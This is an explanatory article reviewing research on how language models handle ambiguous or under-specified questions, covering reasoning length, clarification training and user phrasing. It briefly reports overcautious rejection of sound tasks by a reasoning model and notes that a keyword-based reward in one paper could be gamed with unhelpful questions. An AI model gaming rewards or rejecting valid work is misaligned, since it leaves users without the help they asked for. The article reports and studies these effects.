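Longer reasoning should help if a model can infer the missing condition but answers before doing so. The gains so far are mostly modest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each gained about three points on BrainBench, and GPT-5.2 gained 12 on the relativity test.

On CORE-100, telling models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013. Li and colleagues left each model's reasoning settings at their defaults, so they didn't test the effect of a longer reasoning budget. Nobody has yet reported how selectivity on these pairs changes as one model reasons for longer.

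Zhou and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. With no instruction to verify, it rejected about a quarter of the impossible tasks either way. When told to verify first, the reasoning version rejected fewer impossible tasks (87.8% compared with 96.3%) and wrongly rejected more sound ones (60.0% compared with 35.0%). Perhaps the extra reasoning gave it more opportunity to invent problems, though this is only one model.

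The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. A model can write several paragraphs about fuel, exercise and the weather without mentioning where the car is. Extra text also takes time. In Jo's first study, the median reply took 7.9 seconds with STAR and 4.6 seconds with no instructions.

### Training a model to ask

When a question is ambiguous, more reasoning may not reveal what the user meant. Models seldom ask for clarification by default, and Su and Cardie suggest this is because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful. They propose rewarding models for asking and for expressing uncertainty. If such training works, models should get better at asking when, and only when, they need to.

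In a simple setting, training can teach a model to ask for clarification only when it is needed. *When to Ask, When to Answer* uses dialogues in which the object a speaker means may be unclear. Before training, the model asked a question in 26% of the ambiguous cases and in 52% of the cases that needed none. After training with the paper's method, it asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones.

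Deciding when to stop asking was harder. The trained model asked the right number of questions and then answered correctly in 85% of the dialogues that needed two questions, but in 56% of those that needed three. A common reinforcement-learning method, which rewards a model for good outcomes, worked less well. In one training run, the model learned to stop after one question in 84% of the dialogues that needed more.

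The choice of reward also affects which questions a model learns to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for the information a question brings in with a bonus based on labels marking which requests are ambiguous. The model asked useful questions but too few of them when trained with only the first reward, and more but less useful questions when trained with only the bonus. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a model on questions about images and rewards it partly for using expected keywords, such as "country" or "city". A model could earn that part of the reward with a question that contains the right word but doesn't help.

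These methods are promising, but real users are less predictable than those in the training setups. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses a simulated user who always cooperates, models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and annotators' judgments of what is ambiguous. People who phrase things differently from the annotators might get too many or too few clarifying questions.

Training a model to ask questions is also a poor fix for hidden constraints, where stating an assumption would usually serve the user better. These three methods focus on when and what to ask, so they don't show how well training could teach a model to answer and state its assumption.

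### What can a user do?

For the question about the three cars, the simplest remedy is to name the quantity and give its units:

| What the user wants to know | Clearer question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Which car reached the highest speed, in km/h? | C, at 120 km/h |
| Gain in speed | Which car gained the most speed, in km/h? | A, with 100 km/h |
| Acceleration | Which car had the greatest average acceleration, in km/h per second? | B, with 15 km/h per second |

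Units also make a mistake easier to spot. If the user asks about acceleration and the reply is "C, at 120 km/h", the model has compared speeds. Asking for each car's figure before the final choice makes such a mistake clearer. It also puts the working before the conclusion, which is sensible given Jo's results. However, nobody has tested these wordings on the three-car question.

Users often don't realize that they have left something out, so they can ask the model to state any assumption that would change its answer. For "Which car sped up the most?", a good reply would be "B, if you mean the greatest acceleration, but A gained the most speed overall." This is safer than telling the model to look for a mistake in the question, which led Llama and Qwen to object to most of the questions that had none.

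Users asking for practical advice can help the model by stating what the trip has to achieve and not asking for a one-word answer. If the advice still looks odd, they can ask how it would work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs without instructions. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of them.
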